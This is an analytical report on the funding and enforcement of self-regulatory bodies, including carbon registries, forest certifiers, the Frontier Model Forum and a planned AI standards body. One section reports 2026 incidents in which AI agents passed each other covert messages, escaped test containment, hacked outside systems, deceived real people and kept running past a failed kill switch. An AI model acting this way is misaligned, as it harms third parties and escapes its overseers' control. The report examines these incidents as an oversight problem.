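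This design protects reviewers' independence better than Gold Standard's does, and it discourages developers from inflating their claims. But Verra still collects no levy if it approves nothing, and the levy still depends on the methodology. *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., cites a study of forest methodologies in which the same project could earn up to 14 times as many credits under one as under another. If Verra owned both methodologies, a project that claimed a million tonnes under the generous one would claim about 71,000 under the strict one, and the levy would fall from $230,000 to about $16,400. So the 2025 change removed Verra's financial interest from most decisions about individual claims, but not from decisions about methodologies, which affect many projects at once.

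Under Gold Standard's alternative price, a developer hands over 2 per cent of its credits and pays only 15 cents in cash on each credit, a saving of 10 cents. The two options cost the same when credits sell for $5 each. If they sell for $10, Gold Standard receives $150,000 in cash and credits worth $200,000 from the million-credit project, or $350,000 in total. It therefore gains from a high price, and so from buyers' trust in its credits, whereas Verra earns the same levy on a credit that sells for $2 as on one that sells for $20. But until Gold Standard sells the credits it holds, it would lose money by admitting that some of them were bad.

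### Verra's income since 2014

Verra's dependence on fees grew with the market. ProPublica's *Verra* collects the organisation's American tax filings, and they show grants and donations shrinking from over a third of its income to nearly nothing:

| Year | Revenue | Programme fees | Grants and donations | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $3.6m | 64% | 36% | $0.3m |
| 2019 | $13.9m | 85% | 15% | $7.0m |
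| 2021 | $40.5m | 96% | 4% | $22.9m |
| 2022 | $32.4m | 97% | 2% | $6.2m |
| 2024 | $27.8m | 96% | 0% | −$19.4m |

In 2024 Verra received $5,000 in grants and donations. Most of its other non-fee income was interest and other investment returns, which made up 4 per cent of revenue. Programme fees include charges for reviews and accounts, but most of the fee income comes from the levy on credits, which Ostfeld puts at nearly 80 per cent of revenue in 2023, or $23 million.

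Verra lost money in 2024 after spending heavily on new methodologies, tools and staff. According to its chief executive, Mandy Rambharos, it spent the money because analysts expected the market to recover quickly. The recovery didn't come, and Verra cut jobs that autumn. At today's levy, it would have needed another 84 million credits to cover the loss. Revenue recovered to $30.6 million in 2025 and spending fell by a third, leaving a loss of about $1 million, according to Grantable's *Verra*, which draws on the latest tax return.

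Verra has since sought grants. Verra (2026) described development work, including grants, as a "meaningful contributor" to its 2025 revenue and expected it to grow. Such funding should weaken the link between Verra's income and credits, provided the donors are not large sellers or buyers of credits.

Gold Standard issued 81 million credits in 2025. Its fee schedule charges 20 cents per credit in the least developed countries and 25 cents elsewhere, so issuance fees would have come to roughly $16 million to $20 million if every project had paid in cash. Projects that chose to hand over credits instead would have paid less in cash and perhaps more in value. Refusing the million-credit project would cost Gold Standard somewhat over 1 per cent of that sum, against about 0.7 per cent of Verra's 2025 revenue. Neither loss would endanger the organisation, but a general habit of strictness could,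 by sending developers to a competitor.

### The forest schemes

Certification bodies decide which forests and factories pass, so FSC's own financial interest is in rules that keep firms in the system. The failed Bali motion on chain-of-custody certificates is an example. Firms that handled no certified wood might have given up the certificate, and stopped paying for it, rather than start handling some. But the economic chamber rejected the motion, so its failure is not evidence that FSC's head office put income first.

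When fees scale with turnover, a few large companies matter more to a body's income than many small ones. FSC's chain-of-custody certificates far outnumber its forest certificates, so factories and traders are the natural source of income, although most of the environmental harm happens in forests. FSC also charges membership fees, which differ between the global North and South and, for organisations, by type and size. A big company pays more than a small charity but gets no extra votes.

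Almost half of PEFC's certified area comes under the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Assuming that members' payments are roughly proportional to their certified area, PEFC would lose almost half of its income from members if it refused to renew its endorsement of SFI. No single forest owner could put that much pressure on PEFC. A body that endorses a few large systems can be less sensitive to what happens to any one applicant for certification, but far more sensitive to the few members it deals with directly.

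### The Frontier Model Forum's dues

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) got almost all its revenue from membership dues in the year to June 2024. Its tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, shows total revenue of $2,001,096, made up of $2,000,000 in dues, $2 in interest and $1,094 in miscellaneous income. The FMF received no grants or donations. It gives the same $2 million in its annual report, and $3 million in operating revenue for the following year.

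The FMF does not publish what each company pays, but the totals fit equal dues of $500,000. Four companies had directors on the board in the first year, when the total was $2 million, and six companies belonged in the second, when it was $3 million. The return also lists $500,000 still owed to the FMF in June 2024, which could be one company's dues. The companies may still have split the total differently, for example with the founders paying more.

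If the six companies do pay equally, losing one would cost the FMF a sixth of its income. To lose the same share of its 2025 revenue, Verra would have to lose projects with about 22 million credits in a single year. The saving would be negligible for the company that left the FMF.

| | Carbon programme | FMF |
|---|---|---|
| What brings in more money | More credits | More members |
| What a refusal would be | Rejecting a project or a methodology | Turning away an applicant or driving out a member |
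| Share of income at stake | About 1% for a project of a million credits | About 17% for one company |
| Likely effect of the pressure | Generous counting | Guidance that no member finds unbearable |

The FMF does not declare models safe, so it has nothing to gain from approving more of them. Its staff do have reason to avoid anything that might make a member leave, such as publicly criticising one company's safety record or recommending a measure that only one company could not meet. Any member can leave, however cautious or careless, so the pressure is towards agreement. A company that wanted stronger guidance could in principle threaten to leave too, but if it left, the others would carry on without its objections.

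Dues now add little to the companies' control because the same companies choose the directors. They would matter much more if the FMF appointed outside directors without changing its funding. If a majority of outsiders adopted a recommendation, two companies that opposed it could withdraw a third of the budget. An endowment or multi-year dues commitments would weaken that threat.

The FMF spent $1,026,420 in its first year and ended the year with net assets of $974,676, enough to replace one departing company's assumed dues for nearly two years. After pay, its largest expenses were $202,278 for lawyers and $165,105 for advertising.

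### The AI Safety Fund

The FMF also controls money that outsiders want. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme set up in late 2023, pays for research on the safety of frontier models and on independent ways to test them. The four founding companies contributed, as did the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropies: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The FMF has not said how much each gave.

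At first a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund on behalf of the companies' own association, the FMF. The FMF's first tax return therefore records no grants paid. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the FMF took over. It awarded a second round of more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025, and plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to research. The FMF will then have distributed about two-thirds of the fund.

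Some of the grants pay for tests that governments and the public may use to judge the companies' models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, used its grant for the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs and micrographs. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. A company that wanted its models to look safe could steer money away from such work, or towards tests its models were sure to pass.

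So far the grants do not appear to avoid subjects that could embarrass the donors. The virology test measures an ability that the companies would be embarrassed to have released, and SecureBio's data are available to regulators and academics as well as to the companies. The second round covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, all subjects where bad results are likely. It is harder to tell which proposals the fund turned down. The FMF's annual report lists the donors and describes two of the projects but mentions no outside panel that selects them. Researchers who hope for another grant also have the same reason to be tactful as auditors who hope for another contract.

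### Reputation, reserves and separate auditors

Standard-setters can reply that their income depends on being believed, because a carbon programme that approves bad projects will eventually sell fewer credits. If a scandal over one bad project reduced Verra's fee income by 10 per cent for a year, it would lose about $2.7 million at the 2024 level. Approving a doubtful project of a million credits brings in $227,500. On these figures, refusing the project would make financial sense only if the chance of a scandal were above about 1 in 12.

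The chance may well be higher than that for a flagship project that journalists visit, but it is probably lower for one of several thousand obscure projects, and the harm may come years after the fee. The link between reputation and income was also less clear in practice. Verra's fee income fell by almost a third between 2021 and 2024, but about three-fifths of the fall came in 2022, before the Guardian reported in January 2023 that most of Verra's rainforest credits were probably worthless. Buyers did react to that report. According to Ostfeld, the value of trades across the whole voluntary market fell from $1.9 billion in 2022 to $723 million in 2023.

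Reserves let a body refuse business for a while. Verra ended 2022 with net assets of $52.7 million, about two years' spending at the time. Two years of losses cut this to $24.0 million, or about nine months' spending at the 2025 rate. But Verra built most of its 2022 reserves from levies it collected in the boom years, so the money that protects its independence came largely from approvals.

Verra also requires board members to disclose conflicts of interest at each meeting and withdraw from decisions as appropriate, and staff to disclose theirs every year. These rules deal with personal interests, such as a director owning shares in a project. They cannot deal with Verra's own need for income, because nobody there could withdraw from that interest.

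Separate auditors are supposed to be the main protection, because the firm that checks a project receives none of the levy. Ostfeld objects that the auditors also pay Verra to take part, which creates another financial tie. These fees are too small to worry about. Verra charges each auditing firm between $5,000 and $9,000 a year, so even if all 33 firms active in December 2024 paid the top rate, the total would be under $300,000, or about 1 per cent of Verra's revenue.

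Her other objection is much stronger. Like a forest owner, a carbon developer picks and pays its own auditor, so the auditor also gains if the project passes. Two checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If an auditor and a reviewer each miss one bad project in five, independently, only one in 25 will get past both. If the same pressure leads them to overlook the same projects, as many as one in five could get past both.

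### Whether the money changed any decisions

The best evidence that payment affects judgement concerns auditors. Ostfeld cites the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, who reviewed studies from other industries. In one study, environmental auditors paid by their clients reported pollution up to 70 per cent lower than independent auditors did. There is little reason to expect carbon auditors to do better, because a carbon baseline leaves far more room for judgement than a physical measurement of pollution.

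Coglianese and Giles also examined 95 Verra projects that researchers had found to be heavily over-credited. Of the 33 auditing firms then active, 21 had validated at least one of them, so the failures were not confined to a few rogue firms. This does not show that payment caused the failures, because a firm that faithfully followed a bad methodology could also have validated an over-credited project. Barbara Haya and her colleagues studied four of Verra's forest methodologies and blamed the worst cases more on how developers applied the rules and how poorly auditors checked them than on the written rules. Their finding makes developers' payments to auditors a more likely cause than the levy Verra collects.

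There is less evidence about the standard-setters themselves. In Ostfeld's report, the closest case to a direct example involves the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which assesses the quality of carbon programmes and their methodologies. Verra reportedly resisted the council's plan to review each methodology because it feared that many of its credits would fail and that it would lose reputation and market share. Verra could also have had honest doubts about the council's methods.

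Verra's rule change offers a better test. Before January 2025, Verra lost money when a reviewer cut a claim, and afterwards it lost almost nothing. If fees had been influencing reviewers, the cuts should have grown after the change. Verra has the figures, because it calculates the ratio of claimed to approved tonnes for every invoice. The comparison would need some care, since developers who pay for what they claim should also claim less, and new methodologies came into use at about the same time. Still, Verra could publish those ratios for the years on either side of the change at very little cost, and outsiders would learn more from them than from another conflict-of-interest policy.

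## Enforcement: what each body can do to a member that breaks the rules

Cutting an inflated claim is the mildest way for a body to say no. Dealing with a firm that has already broken the rules requires detection of the breach, a decision on what happened and what should follow, and a penalty that leaves the firm worse off. A body can have one of these without the others. A newspaper can expose a breach that nobody has the power to punish, and severe penalties achieve little if nobody looks for breaches.

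For a firm that thinks only about money, the three multiply:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that the body then acts × cost of the penalty

Suppose a sawmill could save $1 million by mixing uncertified logs into its certified stock, and losing its certificate would cost it $5 million. If investigators catch half of such mills and the body punishes one in five of those caught, the expected penalty is $500,000, so cheating is profitable. Punishing every mill caught would raise the expected penalty to $2.5 million with no extra inspections.

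A private body can withdraw what it has given a firm, such as a label, a registry listing or a membership. It can demand money or credits only if the firm agreed to that in a contract. The cost of the penalty therefore depends on the firm's customers. A paper company that lost FSC's label, for example, would lose few sales unless its buyers insisted on the label.

### Cutting ties at FSC

A forest that breaks FSC's standard can lose its certificate, but the owner's other forests keep theirs. For worse conduct, FSC has a heavier penalty called disassociation, which ends every certificate, licence and membership held by a whole corporate group. FSC's *Policy for Association* page lists six grounds for it: illegal logging or trade in wood, clearing natural forest, destroying areas of high conservation value, violating workers' rights, violating customary or human rights, and using genetically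 modified trees for anything but research. They apply to everything the group does, including operations that have no certificate. The process has five steps:

1. Anyone can send FSC an allegation with evidence. FSC also acts on media reports and court cases.
2. FSC encourages the company and its accuser to settle the matter through dialogue or mediation.
3. If that fails, FSC checks whether the evidence is credible.
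4. If the case needs more work, FSC hires independent investigators whom both sides have approved.
5. A panel of experts decides whether FSC should keep the company, keep it under conditions or cut ties. Only FSC's board can take the last of these decisions.

The chambers have a say in punishment through the board. If the 2014 rule on board votes still holds, three directors from the economic chamber could block a company's expulsion even if the panel wanted it.

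Until 2023, FSC defined a corporate group mainly by majority ownership. It now goes by who controls a company, which makes it harder for an owner to keep a subsidiary's conduct out of FSC's reach by holding only a minority stake.

FSC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) listed nine groups that FSC had ended ties with since 2007. The table adds any later developments that FSC has reported.

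| Group | Cut off | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) | October 2007 | Agreed a return process in May 2024 |
| Danzer | May 2013 | Returned in August 2014 |
| APRIL | August 2013 | Agreed a return process in November 2023; suspended since September 2025 |
| Dalhoff Larsen and Horneman | January 2015 | Returned in November 2017 |
| Vietnam Rubber Group | August 2015 | Still out in July 2021 |
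| BILT Graphic Paper Products | July 2016 | Still out in July 2021 |
| Holzindustrie Schweighofer, now HS Timber | February 2017 | Returned in November 2021 |
| Jari | March 2019 | Still out in July 2021 |
| Korindo | July 2021 | Could apply to return |

Environmental groups started at least three of these cases. Greenpeace complained that a Danzer subsidiary was involved in human rights violations against forest communities in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Forest Stewardship Council terminates relationship with Danzer*. WWF complained about Schweighofer after it and other NGOs had warned for several years of the company's links to illegal logging in Romania. Mighty Earth, an American campaign group, complained about Korindo.

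### Korindo and the case for conditions

Mighty Earth alleged in June 2017 that Korindo had destroyed Indonesian forest to plant oil palms. FSC needed outsiders to find the breach because it does not certify palm oil, so its auditors had no reason to visit the plantations. Korindo's certificates covered operations elsewhere that processed certified timber bought from other producers, and Mighty Earth did not accuse those operations of anything. An auditor could have inspected them every year without learning about the cleared forest.

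FSC's panel confirmed that Korindo had cleared forest of high conservation value, but rejected an allegation that the company systematically used fire to do so. In 2018 the panel recommended that FSC cut ties with Korindo. FSC instead commissioned more analysis, which also found violations of the communities' rights. In November 2019 it let Korindo stay under six conditions, which included ending land clearing, phasing out timber from cleared forest and offering remedy to the affected communities. Korindo had also sent FSC a cease-and-desist letter over the findings that year, and as a compromise FSC published the investigation reports with heavy redactions.

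Korindo then sent its progress reports on time, but it and FSC never agreed on how an independent party should verify them. FSC ended its association with Korindo in July 2021, four years after the complaint.

FSC defends this approach by arguing that expulsion ends its influence. Expelled companies often want to return, but usually only after years in which nobody repairs the damage. APP's case gives this some support, since it took more than 16 years to reach an agreement on its return. But a conditional penalty works only if the company expects expulsion to follow when it fails the conditions. Korindo kept its certificates for more than a year and a half without any outsider verifying that it met the conditions. FSC would have been in a stronger position if it had settled the verification method before agreeing to them.

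In March 2023 FSC's board also let WOB Timber, a teak trader, stay on condition that an independent law firm audit its compliance from 2018 to 2022. FSC reported that the auditors found no evidence of illegal activity and confirmed that the company had stopped buying teak from Myanmar in 2022.

### The way back into FSC

HS Timber returned after a four-year programme. FSC (2021) based its decision to readmit the company on an independent verification, which found that it could trace its timber better and had significantly reduced the risk of buying illegal wood. This is probably the best evidence that disassociation can change a company's behaviour, though FSC was reporting on the success of its own penalty.

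According to FSC's *Asia Pacific Resources International Holdings Ltd. Group (APRIL)* page, APRIL signed a remedy agreement ten years after its expulsion. In September 2025 FSC suspended the process over allegations of violence against an Indigenous community in North Sumatra, involving a company in APRIL's group. APRIL commissioned an independent investigation and wrote a plan to prevent a repeat, and on 3 June 2026 FSC found that it had met the conditions for lifting the suspension.

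By then APRIL had announced, on 28 May, that it planned to buy wood from companies that had reportedly cleared forest after 2020, the cut-off that FSC's members adopted in Bali. It also planned to move its own cut-off for suppliers from 2015 to the end of 2020. FSC (2026) kept the suspension in place, explaining that the 2015 commitment had been an important reason for opening talks with APRIL. APRIL had spent years on the process to get the label, but apparently wasn't willing to give up that wood for it.

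Campaigners think FSC was more lenient with APP. FSC suspended APP's return process in January 2025 and later lifted the suspension. In an announcement titled *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy*, it told participants in its remedy programme that it was responding to that call. According to Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper harms remedy*, environmental groups called the decision premature and said it broke FSC's own policies.

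A government can impose a much heavier penalty than FSC, which can only withhold its label from a company's paper. In November 2026 Indonesia revoked a permit that let an APRIL subsidiary use 338,536 hectares of forest in Riau province, citing alleged peat fires, unauthorised land use and damage to protected areas, according to MET Magazine's *Indonesia Revokes Forestry Licence for APRIL Group's RAPP in Riau*.

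### Verra, Gold Standard and credits that are already gone

A carbon programme can refuse to issue more credits, cancel those still in its registry and demand replacements for the rest, and Verra has done all three, though usually late.

The Kariba project in Zimbabwe began in 2011. Its developer, South Pole, first expected it to earn about 52 million credits, but a Verra-approved methodology raised the estimate to nearly 200 million, according to a New Yorker investigation that Ostfeld cites. Verra's rules did not require South Pole to set a new baseline for ten years, even after it knew about serious problems. Journalists exposed the project in 2023. In September 2025 Verra announced it was cancelling excess credits and seeking compensation for 15 million of them.

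At $5 each, 15 million replacement credits would cost $75 million, which could be a severe penalty if somebody pays it. But Verra left retired credits alone, so companies that had used them against their emissions could keep their claims. The replacements would make up for the missing tonnes only if they did not have the same defect.

Verra also revoked 37 rice-growing projects in China. They were supposed to cut methane by teaching small farmers to use less water, under a methodology open only to small projects. Developers had split large operations into dozens of nearly identical ones, each just under the size limit. Investigators found that some of the irrigation methods were already common in China, and farmers they interviewed had not heard of the projects.

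Shell represented at least nine of the rice projects in dealings with Verra and used nearly two million of their credits to offset its gas shipments. Shortly after Verra ordered compensation, Shell ended its agreement with the Chinese developer, and Ostfeld reports that Shell faced no consequences. A firm that has already sold or used its credits has much less to lose than a furniture factory that needs its certificate next year.

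Auditors are easier to punish because they need Verra's permission for every future job. After the rice case, Verra suspended four auditing firms, but only from agriculture and forestry projects. It had never suspended an auditor before, despite earlier complaints about other projects.

Verra responded differently to C-Quest Capital, which ran cookstove projects in Africa. In 2024 American prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Ken Newcombe, with falsifying data to obtain tens of millions of worthless credits and defrauding investors of more than $100 million. Newcombe, who had warned about manipulated baselines, served on Verra's board until 2023. During his time there, Verra approved the cookstove methodology that C-Quest had helped develop. The auditors who passed the projects had reported no problems. Prosecutors did not accuse them of a crime, and by late 2025 Verra had taken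 no public action against them.

Gold Standard has similar powers, since its technical committee approves projects and it controls the registry. Its having fewer scandals than Verra is weak evidence that it polices its projects better, because researchers and journalists have concentrated on the larger programme. Ostfeld says she chose Verra for its size and its American base. Gold Standard's portfolio is also harder to check from outside, because satellites can photograph a forest in Zimbabwe but can't show whether thousands of families use their new cookstoves. Checking that requires visiting their homes.

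### PEFC and the Malaysian timber complaint

PEFC leaves most enforcement, including the lighter penalties, to organisations it does not run. An auditor can withdraw a forest's certificate, and the national accreditation body can withdraw the auditor's permission to certify. PEFC itself can refuse to endorse a country's system, but this is too heavy a penalty for most breaches because it would punish every certified owner in the country, including those who followed the rules. It could also cost PEFC much of its income.

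In March 2026 Friends of the Earth and RimbaWatch, a Malaysian think tank, reported that timber certified under Malaysia's PEFC-endorsed scheme could still come from deforestation and violations of Indigenous people's rights. Friends of the Earth then complained to the Advertising Standards Authority, Britain's advertising watchdog, about claims on the website of PEFC's British arm. PEFC agreed to revise the claims, according to *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* (Speare-Cole, 2026). The watchdog has no power over the Malaysian scheme's certificates or PEFC's endorsement of the scheme.

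### Responsible Care: an industry programme without sanctions

The best-known test of industry rules without penalties is Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Members of the American chemical manufacturers' association had to join it and pledge to improve their environmental and safety performance, but in the 1990s it had no explicit sanctions for members that failed to improve.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, followed several thousand American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, including plants of firms outside the programme. Using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database of toxic releases reported by plants, they weighted each chemical by how harmful it was and estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally release. Against that benchmark, members' plants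 improved more slowly than other firms' plants. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the effort to others.

The comparison is difficult because firms did not join at random. Heavier polluters were more likely to be members, and they might have improved slowly even without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this statistically and still found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. In a companion study, however, they found that the programme substantially reduced accidents. One plausible reason is that firms do not need a threat to make improvements that also protect themselves. An explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, while the neighbours bear most of the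 harm from legal emissions.

The association later required outside certification of its members' management systems, so these results apply to the earlier version of the programme.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can withdraw

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has no label or credits to withdraw, so the only thing it could withdraw is membership. According to its *Membership* page from September 2024, a company that wants to join must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support outside evaluations and research. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". That wording is loose enough to fit Anthropic both before and after it dropped its pledge to pause.

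The page covers only admission, with no procedure for checking later whether a member still qualifies, hearing a complaint about one or expelling one. The FMF's bylaws may provide for expulsion, as an association's bylaws often do. But the members control the board, so a company's competitors would presumably decide its case, knowing they might later face the same process.

Members must also commit to funding the FMF for at least three years, which weakens the threat of leaving only until the commitment ends. If the founders made the same commitment at the launch, it ended in July 2026. For Amazon and Meta, it would end in about May 2027.

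Expulsion would cost a company its seat and some reputation, and save it perhaps $500,000 a year in dues. The most valuable thing it would lose is access to what the other members know. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.
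- Threats, meaning attempts by outsiders to gain access to models or manipulate them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or a model's ability to act on its own.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop material on handling requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much companies share or how quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) judged the details of the exchange's implementation and use unclear.

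Withdrawing this access would be a strange punishment, because a company that stops hearing about new jailbreaks becomes easier to attack, and the public bears part of the risk. The FMF wants to extend sharing to developers outside its membership, which makes sense for safety but would leave members with even less to lose.

The agreement is also voluntary, so a company that keeps quiet about a dangerous event breaks no rule. It is not an incident-reporting system either. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned against confusing information sharing with incident reporting and incident response, which it described as separate tools with different purposes, and two months later its members needed all three.

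### The 2026 agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into outside systems, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. The most serious case involved OpenAI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, agents in separate test environments had been leaving each other messages since May. On 4 July their tampering caused an outage inside the company. OpenAI revoked the privileges they had gained, patched the system and continued training. Within days the agents had built another message board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

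| Incident | Who found it or made it public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim, a week before OpenAI identified its own models |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | Anthropic, after searching 141,000 transcripts |
| A fourth Anthropic incident, from January | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator |
| Models from both companies try to deceive real people | The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing them |
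| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Australia's prime minister, three months later |

TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's early disclosure, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first* reports Anthropic's search. In the institute's tests, one agent invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. In August, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* noted that detection had taken at least several days in every case, and sometimes weeks or months. The Medicare break-in became public later. By September the two companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had overstepped their bounds, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites.

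The developers imposed most of the consequences on themselves. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of internal agents, slowed its research and paused internal uses of its Astra model that did not meet stricter security standards. Members of Congress introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems, and Governor Newsom's September order in California called for work on a similar "kill switch". Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

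In August more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter calling for cooperation against AI-related cyber threats, as Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026) relayed. The letter imposed nothing on the companies whose own agents had carried out the attacks, and there is no public sign that the FMF or any other industry body penalised them.

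The FMF's admission criteria include safety processes that can delay a model, and OpenAI did delay one. But the FMF had no rule against a member letting its agents into someone else's computers, so it would be unfair to blame it for failing to enforce one. An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour and that the company was developing its own framework. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, the testing firm whose environment had mistakenly given models internet access, promised a white paper on running such tests safely. Writing both documents would fit the FMF's first mandate, to identify best practices.

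A sanction as slow as FSC's would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either. FSC took four years over the Korindo case, but the break-in came only days after OpenAI's outage. Preventing it would have required someone with access to OpenAI's systems and the authority to halt the training run on the day of the outage.

Anyone harmed by a company in FSC's system can file a complaint, and FSC must decide whether to pursue it. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on a teacher's chemistry site and on the personal websites of Polish technology workers. The owners could complain to OpenAI or to the authorities, but the AI industry body had no published procedure for hearing them, and even a slow one would have helped.

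## The planned self-regulatory body for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which could do some of the policing that the FMF does not. It would reportedly be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under government supervision. A trade association may also write a code for its members, but its main job is to promote their interests, and a firm that dislikes the code can usually leave and stay in business. In a multi-stakeholder standard-setter such as FSC, the industry shares control with people outside it, and the rules bind only firms that want the certificate.

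### How FINRA polices brokers

Congress authorized self-regulatory bodies for securities firms in 1938. FINRA, which took its present form in 2007, has more than 3,000 member firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the American public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to give up that business, unlike a company that FSC cuts ties with.

FINRA must file each proposed rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The SEC generally asks for public comments before approving or rejecting a proposal. Some changes, such as most new fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them.

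Discipline also ends with the government:

1. FINRA's staff examine firms, follow up complaints and look for suspicious trades.
2. If a firm contests the charges, a panel hears the case, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry.
3. A firm that loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's penalties are fines, suspension and expulsion. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to compensate customers, for a total of about $70 million. FINRA is funded mostly by its members' fees, but public governors must outnumber industry governors on its board. The members elect some of the industry governors, with equal numbers of seats for small and large firms.

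The strong public presence on FINRA's board goes back to a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, showed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC reported in 1996 that the dealers had undue influence over the NASD, which had failed to enforce its rules against them. The NASD settled by agreeing to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give outsiders at least half of its board seats.

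Supervision doesn't catch everything. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a huge fraud from a member firm for years, and neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered it before he confessed in 2008.

### What reporters have learned about SAFA

Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA in July 2026 that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks before Amodei called for slower development in his essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

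Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Apart from OpenAI's confirmation and Hassabis's proposal, nearly everything public about the plan comes from unnamed sources, so some of it may be wrong or out of date.

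The fullest account is by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It gives SAFA four functions:

- supporting third-party tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying auditors, which in the language of forests and carbon is accreditation.

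The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department already has a small testing centre, but some members doubted it had the resources for the job. Hassabis thought large-scale testing would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for computing power and attract top engineers.

People discussed for chief executive, chair and other posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 adds that they had not contacted everyone on the list. Two possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano,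 have the right expertise but potential conflicts of interest. Barnes runs METR, an evaluator that might need SAFA's certification, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

SAFA would write the benchmarks used to determine which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models at first, but could add them later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules were still undecided.

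The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. 李 attributes the plan's failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, while Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes it to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

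### SAFA beside FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Almost every firm that trades securities with the public | Undecided; no law requires anyone to join |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, usually after public comment | No one outside SAFA |
| How it finds breaches | Its own examiners and trading data | Incident reports and outside auditors; its own tests undecided |
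| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Not set out |
| Board | More public governors than industry governors | Not set out |
| Appeals | SEC, then federal courts | Not set out |
| Funding | Mostly members' fees | Mostly industry, if it follows Hassabis's proposal |

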